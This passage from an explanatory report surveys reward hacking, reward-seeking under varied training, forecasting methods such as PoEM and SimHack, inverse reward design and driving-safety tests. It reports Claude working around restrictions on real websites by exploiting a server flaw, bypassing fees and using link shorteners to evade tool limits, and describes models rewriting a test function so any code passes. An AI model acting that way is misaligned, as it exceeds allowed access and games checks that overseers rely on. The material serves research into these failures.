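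The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. A simplified example, not taken from the framework, shows how this could happen. Suppose a model can handle each environment either with a habit specific to that environment or by working out what the grader rewards. Each habit starts with 1,000 times as much weight as the general strategy. Training runs for 20 rounds, and each round doubles the weight of every strategy that works in that round's environment.

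| Environments | Doublings per habit | Doublings for reward-seeking | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 51% |
| 4 | 5 | 20 | 97% |

With one environment, the habit and reward-seeking grow at the same rate, and the habit stays ahead. With four, each habit is practised in only a quarter of the rounds, while every round strengthens reward-seeking.

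*Physics of RL*, a post that uses a toy model to study the same question, reaches a similar conclusion. The less likely reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training has to be before it dominates. The boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. As one reader commented, this requires reward-seeking to transfer between environments more easily than the model can learn the local skills. If every environment had a different kind of grader, and practice at predicting one didn't help with the next, reward-seeking would also be a set of local habits, and variety would give it no advantage.

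Another commenter objected that arithmetic also works across environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward. The same is true of trying to do what the designer intends. In the example above, it would double in every round, as reward-seeking does, if the graders rewarded it. The final shares of the two strategies would depend on their starting shares and on how often the graders make mistakes. We can therefore predict that varied training favours general strategies over narrow ones, but not that the winning strategy will be a bad one.

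Varied training is the natural remedy for an agent that learns to run right, or to brake for stripes, because it exposes narrow habits that only look like the intended goal. But if the graders are unreliable, it may replace those habits with a general tendency to satisfy graders, which is harder to notice.

### Agents that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives examples of unintended actions that its language model Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. It sorts the actions into four categories: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, bypassing a token or fee requirement for data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. The cases arose during evaluations and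 the company's own use of Claude, and Anthropic judged that those identified so far had minimal real-world impact.

According to a Korean-language summary by the developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), most of the cases were examples of what Anthropic calls persistence, in which a model that cannot finish a task as given works around a restriction instead of stopping. The detailed examples came from ordinary work such as web searches, filling in forms and collecting data. Anthropic thinks it could probably have avoided some of the failures by stating more clearly which targets, actions and parts of the network were allowed. But vague tasks also come up in everyday use, so it also relies on several layers of protection, including alignment training and classifiers.

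These categories describe what Claude did, but several different learned policies would produce the same actions. A model might bypass a restriction because it expects a grader to reward finished tasks, because it has a habit of finishing what it starts, or because it mistakes the restriction for a technical fault. These policies would respond differently to correction. Clearer instructions should help most when the model has mistaken the restriction for a fault, while a model that expects a reward for finishing might follow them only where it expects someone to check. To find out which policy a model had learned, a researcher could use the method of Højmark and colleagues, keeping the task and the restriction the same and changing only what the model believes the grader rewards.

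## Predicting behaviour from the objective and the training plan

Before a training run starts, a designer knows the delegated utility, the starting model and the training recipe. Two methods from autumn 2026 combine this knowledge with records of other runs. Hamidieh and colleagues predict the policy that a new reward would produce, and *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts when a model will begin to cheat on most of its training tasks. Both forecast the results of particular runs, whereas the theories of training dynamics described above concern the kinds of trait that tend to spread. Other researchers start from an agent's observed behaviour and try to infer its goals and predict its decisions in new situations.

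### Adding rewards and multiplying odds

Suppose a company has trained two driving policies from the same starting policy, one to save time and one to keep its distance from people. It wants to know how a car trained on both rewards at once would drive. Hamidieh and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, the company could calculate the answer without further training, using a method they call Product of Experts Mixing (PoEM).

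The main condition is that training keeps each policy close to the starting model. Each policy maximises its expected reward minus β times its divergence from that model, so β is 1/λ, where λ is the optimisation pressure described earlier. The best policy has the same exponential form as before:

π_r(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z_r(x)

Here x is the situation, y is the response, π₀ is the starting model and Z_r(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

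log π_r(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) = r(x, y)/β − log Z_r(x).

The left-hand side, called the log-ratio, is the change in a response's log-probability due to training. It equals the reward divided by β, plus a term that is the same for every response. So if a model is trained on the reward α₁r₁ + α₂r₂, its log-ratio is α₁ times that of the model trained on r₁, plus α₂ times that of the model trained on r₂, plus another term that is the same for every response.

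At the crossing, adding log-ratios means multiplying odds. Suppose the car passes 50% of the time under the starting policy (odds of 1 to 1), 80% under the policy trained to save time (4 to 1), and 10% under the policy trained to keep its distance (1 to 9). If the new reward is the sum of the two trained policies' log-ratios against the starting policy, the odds are 4 × 1/9, or 4 to 9, and the car passes 31% of the time. If the distance term counts double, the odds are 4 to 81 and the car passes 4.7% of the time.

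The result is exact only if both policies start from the same model and use the same β, and if training found the best policy for each reward. It also assumes that the agent alone determines the response. That is true of a written answer, or of a single choice between passing and yielding. But a whole encounter also depends on what the pedestrian does, so for longer stretches of driving the sum would usually be only an approximation.

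If the company does not know the weights, for example because the new reward is a neural network, Hamidieh and colleagues estimate them. They sample some responses, score them with the new reward and subtract the average score for each prompt. They then use linear regression to find the combination of log-ratios that best fits these scores. In their experiments with simple text rewards, about 100 prompts with four responses each gave nearly the same weights as the full set of samples.

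### Comparing the forecasts with real training

To test the method, they also trained models on the target rewards and compared the results with the forecasts. Most of the models were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Some of the rewards were simple formulas for qualities such as formality or readability, and others were neural networks fitted to human preferences.

When the target was a weighted sum of earlier rewards, the forecasts were good. On mathematics problems, where the target rewarded both correct and short answers, the predicted accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the trained model's, and the predicted length was within 15 tokens (short pieces of text). The best of the existing models was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

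The median forecast error on the simple text rewards, with fitted weights, was 28% of the reward gained in training for models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It was 19% for models trained with DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of responses. Repeating the real training with a different random seed gave median errors of 12% for GRPO and 17% for DPO, so part of the forecast error comes from random variation between training runs, which no forecast could remove.

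The DPO results also show that a forecast can be accurate about the score but wrong about the behaviour. Even with the true weights, the predicted policy earned a similar reward to the trained policy, but in only 13 of 32 cases was it closer to the trained policy than the starting model was. With GRPO it was closer in all 32. An accurate forecast of the score is little use to a designer who wants to protect pedestrians if the car earns that score by driving differently than predicted.

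The forecast must also account for how the algorithm treats the size of rewards. Under the formula, multiplying the time reward by ten would raise the odds of passing from 4:1 to about 1,000,000:1. But GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, and DPO uses only which of two responses is better, so multiplying the whole reward by ten would change nothing under either algorithm. Hamidieh and colleagues correct for this by adjusting the weight on the combined log-ratios.

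### Rewards that are not sums of earlier ones

Most new rewards are not exact sums of old ones. The method can still work, because trained policies seem to differ in fewer ways than their rewards do. Hamidieh and colleagues took ten models trained on varied rewards and tried to reconstruct each from the other nine. The nine rewards explained a median of 50% of the variation in the tenth, whereas the nine log-ratios explained 88%. One explanation they suggest is that a starting model has only a few kinds of behaviour that are easy to amplify, whatever the reward.

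They measure in advance how well the existing models can represent a new reward, and call this coverage. It is the share of the variation in the new reward's scores that the fitted combination explains on responses it was not fitted to. They left out each of 50 models in turn and predicted it from the rest of its group. They counted a forecast as a failure if it recovered less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the trained model than the starting model was. Of the 23 forecasts with higher coverage, 3 failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with lower coverage.

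No single threshold for good coverage works in every case. In one group, every score fell below the cut-off used for the others, so the researchers split that group at its median. In another, coverage was near zero, but the forecasts still recovered more than half of the gain.

High coverage doesn't rule out a rare exploit. Suppose the combined policy produces an exploit once in 100,000 responses, and the new reward for it is 15β higher than the fitted combination's. The ideal trained policy multiplies the exploit's odds by e¹⁵, or about 3.3 million, so the exploit makes up 97% of that policy's responses. But a sample of 2,000 responses from the combined policy has a 98% chance of not containing the exploit, in which case the exploit doesn't affect coverage.

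A short training run might also miss the exploit, just as a car can finish training without a collision. The forecast would then look accurate, but a longer run could prove it wrong. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They have not tested whether PoEM predicts such unintended effects, or how it performs with larger models, longer training or different training prompts.

### Simulating the spread of reward hacking

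Deng and colleagues forecast one failure, reward hacking, in which a model scores well in a way the designer did not want. Their models learn to solve programming problems and earn full reward if their code passes either the real tests or a weaker check. In one environment, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its code but isn't shown the function, so it can write its own version that passes any code.

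They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. Repeated runs of the same recipe reach onset at different times, so the forecast is a range of times with probabilities. The simulation works as follows:

1. For each programming problem, record the probabilities that the model's next answer will be correct, a hack or something else. This is the behavioural state, and the researchers estimate its initial value by sampling answers from the starting model.
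2. Take the problems that the training plan schedules for this step and draw the planned number of answers to each at random from these probabilities.
3. Update the probabilities for every problem according to which of the drawn answers earned reward.
4. Repeat to the end of the plan, then run the whole simulation again many times.

The simulator contains no language model, so it runs on an ordinary processor at negligible expense. In simplified form, the update rule is

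new state ∝ m(B) × old state + b(B)

where B is the batch of drawn answers. The factor m amplifies or suppresses behaviour that already exists, and b adds new tendencies. Both can carry an effect from one problem to another, so a successful hack on one can make hacking likelier on the rest. The working version applies the same kind of rule to log-odds instead of probabilities. The researchers fit m and b to a few real training runs, called reference runs, and then reuse them for other recipes.

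The simulator weighs each answer by its reward relative to other answers to the same problem, as GRPO does. Code that runs earns 0.5 points, and passing either check adds 3. If one of 16 answers is a hack and the other 15 run but fail, the hack scores about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight of those 15 are correct, the hack scores only 0.9 above. Training therefore reinforces a hack over four times as strongly on a problem the model can't solve as on one it solves half the time.

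### Why the starting rate was not enough

Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacks more often at the start of training could take substantially longer to reach onset than one that hacks less often. They also found that the same starting model reached onset at very different times under different training recipes.

Part of the explanation is that a larger sample is more likely to include a rare hack. If a model hacks 1% of the time, the chance of at least one hack is 15% among 16 answers and 47% among 64. In the experiments, sampling more answers per problem did lead to earlier hacking.

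The order of the problems also matters. Training on easy problems first, a common practice, led to hacking sooner than many other orders did. Deng and colleagues suggest this happens because the hard problems come late in training, when few correct answers are available to compete with the hacks.

Some hacks also spread more easily than others. The simulator estimates how strongly hacking on each problem encourages hacking elsewhere. For the problem it ranked highest, one answer listed the correct results for three grid sizes and returned 0 for every other size. Such answers were rarer than ordinary mistakes at first, but they eventually became dominant.

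### How accurate the simulations were

Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs over 33 recipes, with more than 19 million answers. For the main test, they fitted the simulator to ten of these runs, all from a 0.6-billion-parameter model trained on one recipe, and used it to forecast runs of a 4-billion-parameter model on eight recipes. The recipes differed in the order of problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem.

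For comparison, they split ten real runs of each target recipe into two groups of five, used one group to predict the other, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| | Simulation | Five real runs of the target recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Error in median onset | 11.3% | 23.5% |
| Rank correlation across recipes | 0.85 | 0.67 |

The rank correlation measures how well each method orders the recipes from earliest to latest onset, with 1 for a perfect order.

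The simulation could beat real training because onset varies so much from run to run that the median of five real runs is a noisy estimate, while the simulator produced 100 trajectories for each recipe. With enough real runs, training would presumably do better.

Both methods had an error of exactly zero on one of the eight recipes, which had a low learning rate. This is probably because the runs never reached onset, in which case the researchers record the final step. Without that recipe, the average errors would be 12.9% and 26.9%.

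The advantage almost disappears for early onsets. The researchers also scored each forecast of the step by which the earliest fifth of runs reach onset, with a heavier penalty for predicting it too late. The average loss was 7.9% for the simulation and 8.3% for the real runs. A cautious designer would probably care more about this step than about the median, because it concerns the runs that go wrong soonest.

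The forecasts were also useful for choosing a training plan. Deng and colleagues designed several problem orderings by hand to delay hacking, picked the four that looked best in simulation, and trained models on them. On average, hacking began 96.6% later than with four standard orderings. However, they didn't train models on the orderings that did worse in simulation, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from using the simulator to select orderings and how much from the hand-made designs.

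The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, while a single run of the larger model averages about 49, so the method takes little compute for a designer with many plans to compare. The forecast also needs an estimate of the starting behaviour, for which the researchers sampled each of 992 problems 1,024 times, or about a million answers. They need to do this only once for each starting model.

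### What the simulator has to know in advance

The simulator can forecast only behaviour that somebody has defined and can detect. The reference runs and the new plan must use the same environment and draw on the same set of problems. If hacking never appears in the reference runs, they contain no evidence of how it spreads.

A version for the crossing might use the categories "yields", "passes safely" and "other". A car that sounds its horn until the pedestrian steps back would count as passing safely, so a forecast that safe passing will increase would seem reassuring even if the increase came from this behaviour.

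Very rare behaviour is hard to forecast even when it has its own category. If no hack appears in the initial sample for a problem, the estimated probability of a hack is zero, and the simulator replaces that zero with a small positive number. The forecast for such problems could therefore depend partly on which number the researchers chose.

### Two explanations for the same behaviour

A designer can observe a trained agent and try to predict what it will do in other environments. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* examines how far such predictions can succeed in principle. It assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, and that the observer can see its decisions and their results. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the training environment.

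Even then, the agent's next decision may be impossible to predict. In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B to help as many patients as possible recover. Blood pressure also affects recovery, and 40% of patients have theirs under control. The hospital then gives everyone a second drug that brings blood pressure under control. The table shows the predicted recovery rates under two causal models.

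| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

The two models make the same predictions about everything that anyone could observe in training. An AI with either model prescribes B at first, but an AI with the second model switches to A when the new drug arrives. The observer can't tell which model the AI has, and knowing its objective doesn't help, because the objective is the same in both cases.

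The models can differ because the training data cover only patients whose blood pressure was already under control. Half of these patients recover with A, and all of them recover with B. Nobody has observed the other 60% of patients with controlled blood pressure. If their blood pressure were controlled, B would cure two-thirds of them and A none in the first model, while A would cure all of them and B none in the second.

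For the car, the change might be that a city installs warning lights at every crossing. If only the busiest crossings had lights during training, we can't tell from the car's behaviour there how it predicts lights will affect pedestrians on quiet streets.

### Decisions an observer can rule out

The observer can still set bounds. Patients who recover and whose blood pressure was already under control make up 20% of all patients with A and 40% with B. The others could add 0 to 60 percentage points. The recovery rate with the second drug must therefore be between 20% and 80% for A, and between 40% and 100% for B. The AI could believe that B is anywhere from 40 points worse than A to 80 points better.

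To be certain that the AI will not choose A, the observer needs the worst case for B to be better than the best case for A. In this example, that means

P_B(controlled, recovers) − P_A(controlled, recovers) > P(not controlled).

The left side is 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the observer can't rule out A. If 90% of patients already had controlled blood pressure, with the same recovery rates among those patients, the left side would be 0.45 and the right side 0.1, so the AI would certainly avoid A. Prediction is therefore easier when the new conditions were already common in training.

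Watching the agent in several environments narrows the bounds, as does knowing part of the causal structure. Weaker assumptions widen them. For example, *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an AI that has learned its own idea of recovery, which agrees with the real one in at least 90% of the cases where a patient recovers. The AI could then believe that B is up to 64 points worse. If the AI's idea of recovery may be unrelated to the real one, the observed behaviour places no limit on the AI's preference. The same is true if the observer knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, because for each treatment there is then some causal model that would justify it.

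We also cannot be certain what the AI will believe about harm. In training, 40% of patients recover with A and 40% fail to recover with B. If A is the default, the AI could believe that B harms anywhere from 0% to 40% of patients.

These bounds allow for every causal model that fits the data, however strange. They are therefore guarantees, but they may be far too pessimistic as forecasts, for the same reason that counting every consistent goal predicted behaviour badly. A trained network is probably much more likely to learn some of these models than others. Its behaviour in training doesn't show which ones, so the observer needs evidence about the network itself.

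### Inferring the reward of an agent that is still learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain an agent's behaviour. A designer already knows u, but the agent may have learned a different goal, which this inference might reveal. Most methods assume that the agent already behaves almost optimally, which is untrue of a car early in training.

Some methods infer an agent's reward from how its behaviour changes as it learns. If a self-driving car brakes earlier after each near miss, for instance, near misses probably lower its reward. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, assume that each update moves the policy in the direction that most increases its reward, and infer the reward from the sequence of policies. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) works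 from recorded states and actions, but assumes that the observer knows the learning rule and the size of its steps.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines what an observer can infer with weaker assumptions. It first considers a "no-regret" learner, whose average loss compared with the best fixed policy shrinks to zero over time. An observer can identify good actions by assuming that the learner's latest action is the best one, but can't generally infer how much better it is than the alternatives.

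Their proof uses a learner that always takes the same action. This behaviour is optimal if that action earns 1 and every other action earns 0, but also if every action earns the same amount. Similarly, a car that always yields could have a collision penalty of 600,000 or 210 million. These penalties would lead to very different driving at a crossing where the risk is lower.

We can infer more about a learner's estimated rewards if it occasionally makes mistakes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner that chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(k × estimated reward), where k measures how consistently it picks the better action. If it yields 90% of the time and passes 10%, its estimated reward is higher for yielding than for passing by log(9)/k, or about 2.2/k. This calculation uses the identity behind PoEM in reverse, to infer rewards from behaviour, with a starting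 policy that chooses the two actions equally often.

The observer has to know k, because the gap is 2.2 points if k is 1 and about 2,200 if k is 0.001. If the observer knows k and the learner's estimates improve quickly enough, the observer's average error shrinks to zero. But the observer has no estimate until the learner has tried every action at least once. For a car that passes once in a million encounters, that would typically take about a million encounters.

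Another approach is to combine evidence from several imperfect agents. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume the observer knows, for each agent, a limit on how far its behaviour falls short of the best possible. Each agent's behaviour then rules out some reward functions, and the observer keeps those consistent with all the agents.

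At the original crossing, suppose delay loses one point per second and the collision penalty is unknown. The observer knows that one driver, who always yields, scores within 1 point of the best policy. Passing must then score at most −4, so the penalty is at least 400,000. The observer also knows that another driver, who always passes, scores within 2 points of the best policy. Passing must then score at least −7, so the penalty is at most 700,000. The observer can therefore place the penalty between 400,000 and 700,000 without knowing which driver has the better policy.

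Kim and colleagues prove that adding agents never enlarges the set of possible rewards. If the agents' behaviour is varied enough, the observer can recover rewards that make the best policy optimal, even when none of the agents comes close to that policy. But the stated limits have to be true. If the driver who always passes actually falls 20 points short, the penalty is 2.5 million, well outside the range. Some ambiguity usually remains, because no observation can rule out a reward that is the same for every action. In the example, fixing the points for delay removed this possibility.

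### Forecasting a harm that nobody has listed

Suppose nobody at the company has considered that the car might frighten pedestrians, so fright appears in neither the utility function nor the data. If PoEM worked for driving, people could run the policy it produces, and might notice the omission when they saw the car pass close behind someone. Hamidieh and colleagues think previews would be most useful for effects the reward doesn't measure, though they have tried them only on quantities they chose to measure. A preview would also miss any new way of frightening people that no combination of the existing policies could produce.

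A simulator like that of Deng and colleagues produces only the frequencies of categories that somebody has already chosen, so it could not give the first warning. A causal influence diagram has a similar limitation, since someone must first include fright as a variable. The simulator would become useful once a person had noticed the problem. The researchers kept the text of the answers from their training runs, so they could add a category, relabel the old answers and refit the simulator without new training runs. A car company could do the same with recordings of its reference runs.

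If the bounds in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* show that the car will never choose to pass within a metre of anyone in the new conditions, they rule out every harm that requires such a pass, including harms nobody has considered. But this works only when the observer can specify what will change. Reward inference helps less, because a reward function fitted to positions and speeds has no separate term for fright. A car that had learned to value frightening people would appear to value speed or closeness instead.

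The preview therefore seems the most promising way to discover a new harm, but someone watching it has to see the harm happen. If the predicted car frightens a pedestrian in 1% of encounters, people who watch 300 encounters have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If it does so once in 100,000 encounters, they would have to watch about 300,000 for the same chance.

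## Testing and revising a utility function under uncertainty

A designer who is unsure of a forecast can still limit the damage if it is wrong. One way is to have the agent treat its delegated utility as evidence about what the principal wants, rather than as definitive. The designer can also question people, test the agent and revise u. Eventually the principal has to decide whether the agent is good enough to use.

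### Inverse reward design

Designers usually write a utility function with certain situations in mind and check that the agent behaves well in them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "inverse reward design" for inferring what a designer really wants from the function they wrote. They assume that this function produces good behaviour in the training environment, but assume nothing about its effects elsewhere.

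Utility in their model is a weighted sum:

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is a course of events, φ(ξ) lists its features, such as seconds of delay and number of collisions, and w gives the points for each feature. The designer's true weights are w*, but the designer writes down w̃ while thinking of the training environment M̃. The likelihood of writing w̃ is

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × w* · φ̃)

where φ̃ is the average of the features that an agent with weights w̃ would produce in M̃. The product w* · φ̃ is therefore the true utility of the behaviour in training. β measures the designer's skill. At 0 the designer picks weights at random, and at high values the designer nearly always picks weights that work about as well as any in training.

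Bayes' rule turns this into a posterior, which gives the probability of each set of true weights once the agent has seen w̃:

P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β × w* · φ̃) / Z(w*)

P(w*) is the prior probability of w*. Z(w*) is the sum of the same exponential over every function the designer could have written. Dividing by Z(w*) makes w̃ count as evidence for w* only if w̃ does better than the alternatives when judged by w*.

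Suppose the designer has tested the car only at the original crossing, where yielding loses 5 points and passing carries a 1 in 100,000 risk of collision. The designer can choose a collision penalty of 100,000, which makes the car pass, or 600,000, which makes it yield, and chooses 600,000. β is 1, and the car initially treats three possible true penalties as equally likely.

| True penalty | True score for passing | True score for yielding | Chance of writing 600,000 | Posterior |
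|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | −1 | −5 | 2% | 1% |
| 600,000 | −6 | −5 | 73% | 42% |
| 210 million | −2,100 | −5 | almost 100% | 57% |

The designer wrote a penalty of 600,000, but the most probable true penalty is 210 million. Yielding is the better choice at this crossing under either figure, but a principal with the higher penalty had far more to lose by not yielding, so would almost never have chosen that option.

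The difference matters at a safer crossing, where the risk is 1 in 10 million. A car that takes the 600,000 figure literally expects to lose only 0.06 points by passing, so it passes. A car that averages over the posterior expects to lose about 12 points, so it yields.

### Terrain absent from training

In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She never thinks of lava, and the training map has none. Every route on that map has a lava count of zero, so the weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood, and the calculation leaves the robot's uncertainty about lava unchanged.

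That is the right conclusion, but the robot still has to act on it. Suppose it thinks a square of lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10 points. The average is 0, so a robot that maximises expected utility walks straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

choose ξ to maximise min over w of w · φ(ξ)

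If going round the lava loses 2 points and crossing it might lose 10, the robot goes round.

Worst-case planning requires the designer to choose a reference point for the features. Adding the same constant to the features of every option can change which option has the best worst case, although it doesn't change which has the highest expected utility. If one option's features are all set to zero, it scores 0 under every set of weights, and the robot picks it unless another option scores above 0 under all of them. Giving the starting position a score of zero therefore makes the robot tend to stay put when it is very unsure. This may suit a robot beside a lava field but could bring back the car that never moves.

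In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. Robots that used the inference and worst-case planning crossed lava less often than robots that took Alice's function literally. This was true even when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 numbers describing each square. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it could label lava as a target.

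The method also helped with a simple form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test map, one classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The robot using the method headed for a target that both sensors classified as one.

A robot that avoids whatever it hasn't encountered before will also avoid good things. For example, a car that plans for the worst case might refuse to use any crossing where the city has installed warning lights, if its training environment had none. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. They expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be a better use of the posterior than planning for the worst case.

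### Mistakes that do not fit the model

The inference depends on a model of how designers make mistakes, so a wrong model can lead the car to a wrong conclusion. Suppose that in training the car passed close behind people crossing the road, and the designer didn't notice that this frightened them. In the earlier example, each close pass lowered U by about 28 points. Under the model with β = 1, a designer who cared about fright and could have written a function that made the car slow down would choose the worse function only about once in 1.8 trillion times. The car would therefore become almost certain that the principal doesn't mind frightening people.

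So the method can protect people from a danger that was absent in training, but if the designer overlooked a danger that was present in training, the method treats the oversight as evidence that the designer accepts that danger. Lowering β to 0.01 avoids this, because the method then assigns a 43% chance to the designer making the same mistake. But the car could then no longer distinguish a true collision penalty of 100,000 from one of 600,000.

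Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and doesn't allow for systematic bias, and that the prior has to include something close to the true utility. If a robot perceives terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there may be no weighted sum of the three that matches what Alice wants.

### Choosing the next question

A finished utility function shows only which behaviour the designer thinks is best in the training environment. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes how to learn more about what the designer wants by asking them to compare two flawed functions.

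One example is a program that buys plane tickets for Alice, who would pay $5 to avoid a stopover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the program's weights until it picks the right ticket, a $7 non-stop flight, but she forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly chose one. Later it buys a cheap overnight ticket. Inferring her preferences from the final weights can't prevent this, because those weights are compatible with her either liking or disliking overnight flights.

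The active version offers her two functions that both ignore stopovers. With the first, the agent would buy an $8 daytime flight, and with the second, a $6 overnight flight. Neither flight is the best available. She picks the first function, so the program learns that avoiding an overnight flight is worth more to her than the $2 difference in price.

The program chooses the question with the highest expected information gain:

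gain = H(answer) − E[H(answer | U)]

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is large when the program can't predict the answer. The second term is large when the designer would answer more or less at random whatever U is, so subtracting it rules out questions that are merely confusing. In another type of question, the program fixes most of the weights and asks the designer to set the rest, perhaps with a slider, while watching how the behaviour changes.

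In one simulated test, asking as few as five small questions, even randomly chosen ones, led to better decisions in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Choosing questions for their information value worked better still, and its advantage over random choice grew over time because a random question was unlikely to address the little uncertainty that remained.

The tests involved no people. The simulated designer's errors followed the same formula, with the same β, that the program assumed, so the tests couldn't show what happens when real designers err differently. Mindermann and colleagues also note that their method can't learn the weight of a feature that never appears in training. The method would therefore help with overnight flights but not with lava.

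### Choosing the next environment

To learn about lava, the designer needs to see some. He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, have the robot choose the next environment for the designer to look at. Each round works as follows:

1. The designer writes a utility function that works in the environments seen so far, or only in the newest one.
2. The robot updates its posterior over the true weights.
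3. It samples candidate environments and estimates how much a new function from the designer would reduce its uncertainty in each.
4. It shows the designer the most informative one, together with the behaviour that the current function produces there.

The method was tested on a simulated car that had to merge into the left lane among other cars and traffic cones. The utility function had six terms, including speed, distance from other cars and control effort. With simulated designers, revising the function in environments chosen by the method led to better driving in new environments than revising it in random environments or the most crowded ones. Crowded roads were less useful because earlier revisions had often dealt with their problems. In one case, the informative environment was a nearly empty road with two other cars, where the current function led to a crash.

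Fourteen robotics experts from He and Dragan's institution then designed utility functions over four rounds with each method. No true utility was known, so He and Dragan counted violations of seven rules, such as not colliding and staying on the road. The informative environments led to the fewest violations on average.

In some of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, the car broke none of the seven rules. In several of these, it narrowly avoided a collision. A search for rule violations would have missed these environments, and it could also miss close passes behind pedestrians. He and Dragan's method lets the designer see such a pass and object to it, though the designer may then need to add a new feature. He and Dragan describe how to add one by recalculating the posterior from all the earlier functions.

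The method can propose only environments from its development set, so if the simulator has no lava, it will never propose one with lava. He and Dragan warn that if conditions on the road are drastically different from those in development, the robot can still fail in ways nobody anticipated.

### Ratings from pedestrians

A car's reward function affects pedestrians who did not design it. In an experiment at the University of Warwick, 124 students used a keyboard to move an on-screen pedestrian across the path of a simulated car. The car's reward had three terms, for speed, progress towards its destination and smooth steering, with an infinite penalty for a collision.

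The researchers trained 125 versions of the car in advance, with each term raised to one of five powers. After each encounter, students rated the safety of the car's speed, position and steering from −3 (very unsafe) to +3 (very safe). Their three ratings determined which version they met next. Each student had 50 encounters, in five blocks of ten, and every block began with the same standard version.

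Over the first ten encounters, the median rating rose significantly, from −1.33 to −0.66. Ratings of position and steering accounted for the gain, while ratings of speed stayed near zero. Ratings also improved within the second block, but not significantly within the last three blocks. The researchers suggest that the cars may have reached the best performance possible with the 125 versions, or that students had adjusted their expectations. Cars driven by a person had a median rating of 1.67, far above that of the trained cars, whose training the researchers had deliberately left incomplete.

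Much of the improvement came right after the first encounter, so some of it may reflect students getting used to the task. Ratings of a comparison car with a fixed reward stayed steady from block to block, which is evidence against that explanation, but students didn't meet that car until their seventh encounter.

The larger limitation is that none of the three terms refers to the pedestrian. A student who felt the car had come too close could only give it a low rating for position, which changed how strongly the reward favoured progress towards the destination. As with the learned weights discussed earlier, the ratings could not add a missing term. To add one, the researchers would have had to ask people what was wrong.

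Anyone who later revises a utility function also needs to know why its designers chose it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers keep a public document recording what the system optimises, which measures they considered, why they chose them, and what would lead them to revise the document. A car company could record that it left out fright because it had no way to measure it, and commit to reviewing that choice after a certain number of complaints. Such a record could also help with inverse reward design, which requires knowing what environments the designer had in mind.

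### How many crossings a test needs

Suppose a car gets through n independent crossings without a collision. If its true risk per crossing is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest risk still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20. The rule gives the earlier figure of about 3 million collision-free crossings for a risk below one in a million. If the car has one collision, the same bound requires about 4.7 million crossings in total. Two collisions raise that to about 6.3 million.

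Good cars often fail such a test. A car with half the permitted risk has only a 22% chance of completing 3 million crossings without a collision. A bad car can also pass by luck, and trying many versions makes this more likely. If a designer tries 20 versions, each with a risk exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. A version that passes after trial-and-error tuning against a fixed test therefore needs a fresh test.

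The test crossings also have to resemble those the car will meet. If parked vans hide the pavement at one crossing in twenty, a car needs about 60 million crossings in ordinary driving to encounter 3 million with vans. Revising u can change the policy everywhere, so strictly speaking the count starts again after each revision.

### Waymo's driving record

The largest body of evidence from real roads comes from Waymo, Google's sister company, whose driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer involving a serious injury or death. Seven crashes injured a pedestrian, compared with about 93 expected from human drivers, a reduction of 93%. Seven is a small count, but if the human figure is accurate, the reduction is at least 85% with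 95% confidence.

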